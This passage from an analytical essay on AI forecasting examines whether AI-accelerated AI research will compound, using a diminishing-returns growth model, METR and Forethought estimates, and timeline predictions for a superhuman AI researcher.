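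This division of credit is somewhat ambiguous. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too. But the division matters for a forecast because AI's direct contribution could keep growing as the models improve, while the contribution of experimental compute depends on money and chips, and growth in both will probably slow from about 2028.

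### Diminishing returns

The main obstacle to feedback is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers try the easier improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, developers compensated by hiring more people and buying more compute every year. According to the German version of METR's findings in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because, with ideas getting harder to find, it would take a remarkable increase in other inputs.

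Faster progress uses up ideas faster. Cotra points out that the number of human researchers still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing to sustain the faster pace. If AI multiplied research labour by ten and then stopped improving at research assistance, progress would jump and then gradually slow down.

The equation for algorithmic progress from Whitfill and colleagues' compute model shows when feedback would win. If A is the efficiency of algorithms and R is research effort, then

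growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, and slows down if it is smaller. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last. With λ = 0.8, each takes 15% more.

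This condition is harder to meet because research also needs compute for experiments. If research effort grows only as the number of researchers to the power of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, and experimental compute stays fixed, λ has to be more than 1.8 times β. Whitfill and colleagues roughly estimated λ/β at 0.95, which is too low with or without this adjustment, although they estimated the effect of extra compute, not extra researchers. By that estimate, AI could make research much faster without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, and developers would still need more chips to keep up the pace.

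Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* is somewhat more optimistic about feedback. It estimates that an AI able to fully automate AI research would at first speed up software progress to about 8 times its 2020–2024 rate, with a range from 2 to 32. After adjusting for compute shortages and for AI researchers getting smarter over time, it gives a probability of about 60% that progress would keep accelerating. That leaves about a 40% chance that diminishing returns would stop the acceleration, even after full automation.

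Before full automation, the speed-up can grow for another reason. Suppose AI does part of the research instantly and humans do the rest at their usual speed. Research is then twice as fast if humans do half of the work, 10 times as fast if they do a tenth, and 20 times as fast if they do a twentieth. The last stages of automation therefore bring the largest gains, but only if AI can take over the remaining tasks. McCandlish notes that METR concluded AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

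### Which way to correct the forecast

After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They calculate that AI already speeds up research as much as *AI 2027* forecast for five months later, even though that scenario overestimated how fast capabilities would improve in 2025.

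This also reversed an earlier correction. Their December 2025 model had pushed the full automation of coding back by three to five years, largely because they had come to expect AI to help less with research before that point. They had in effect dampened their forecast, and METR's estimate suggests they were wrong to do so.

Other people who find METR's report credible expect less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year also applies only if the acceleration compounds. One doubling of the pace, measured over one year at one company, can't show whether the acceleration will compound.

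For forecasts up to a year ahead, the choice of curve makes little difference. After one year, the curves in the table above range from 2.4 to 3.7 doublings, so the highest forecast is about 2.4 times the lowest. That gap is hardly larger than the usual error in a measured time horizon. Using a growth rate from after the acceleration matters much more.

Over longer horizons, even the direction of the correction is uncertain. A forecaster who thinks d is equally likely to be above or below 1 should leave the median forecast undampened, because the true curve is equally likely to be above or below the exponential. The average forecast would be higher. If d is equally likely to be 0.92 or 1.1, expected growth is 6.4 doublings after two years and 11 after three, compared with 6 and 9 for the exponential. Uncertainty about feedback is therefore no reason to dampen a forecast, and it makes very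 fast growth more likely.

AI speeding up AI research doesn't automatically cancel a specific reason for a slowdown, though. If compute growth halves in 2028 and algorithmic progress slows along with it, AI would have to double the pace of progress again to keep the trend straight. The speed-up METR estimated can't provide that extra doubling, because it's already included in the recent growth that forecasters extrapolate.

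If AI's contribution is compounding, Anthropic's index should rise by clearly more than 29 points over the year to October 2027. Another gain of about 29 points would mean that AI's help and the other inputs had only kept up with diminishing returns, and the undampened trend would have been right. A gain closer to the earlier 15 points would suggest that much of the acceleration was temporary, and forecasters who had dampened the faster trend would have done better.
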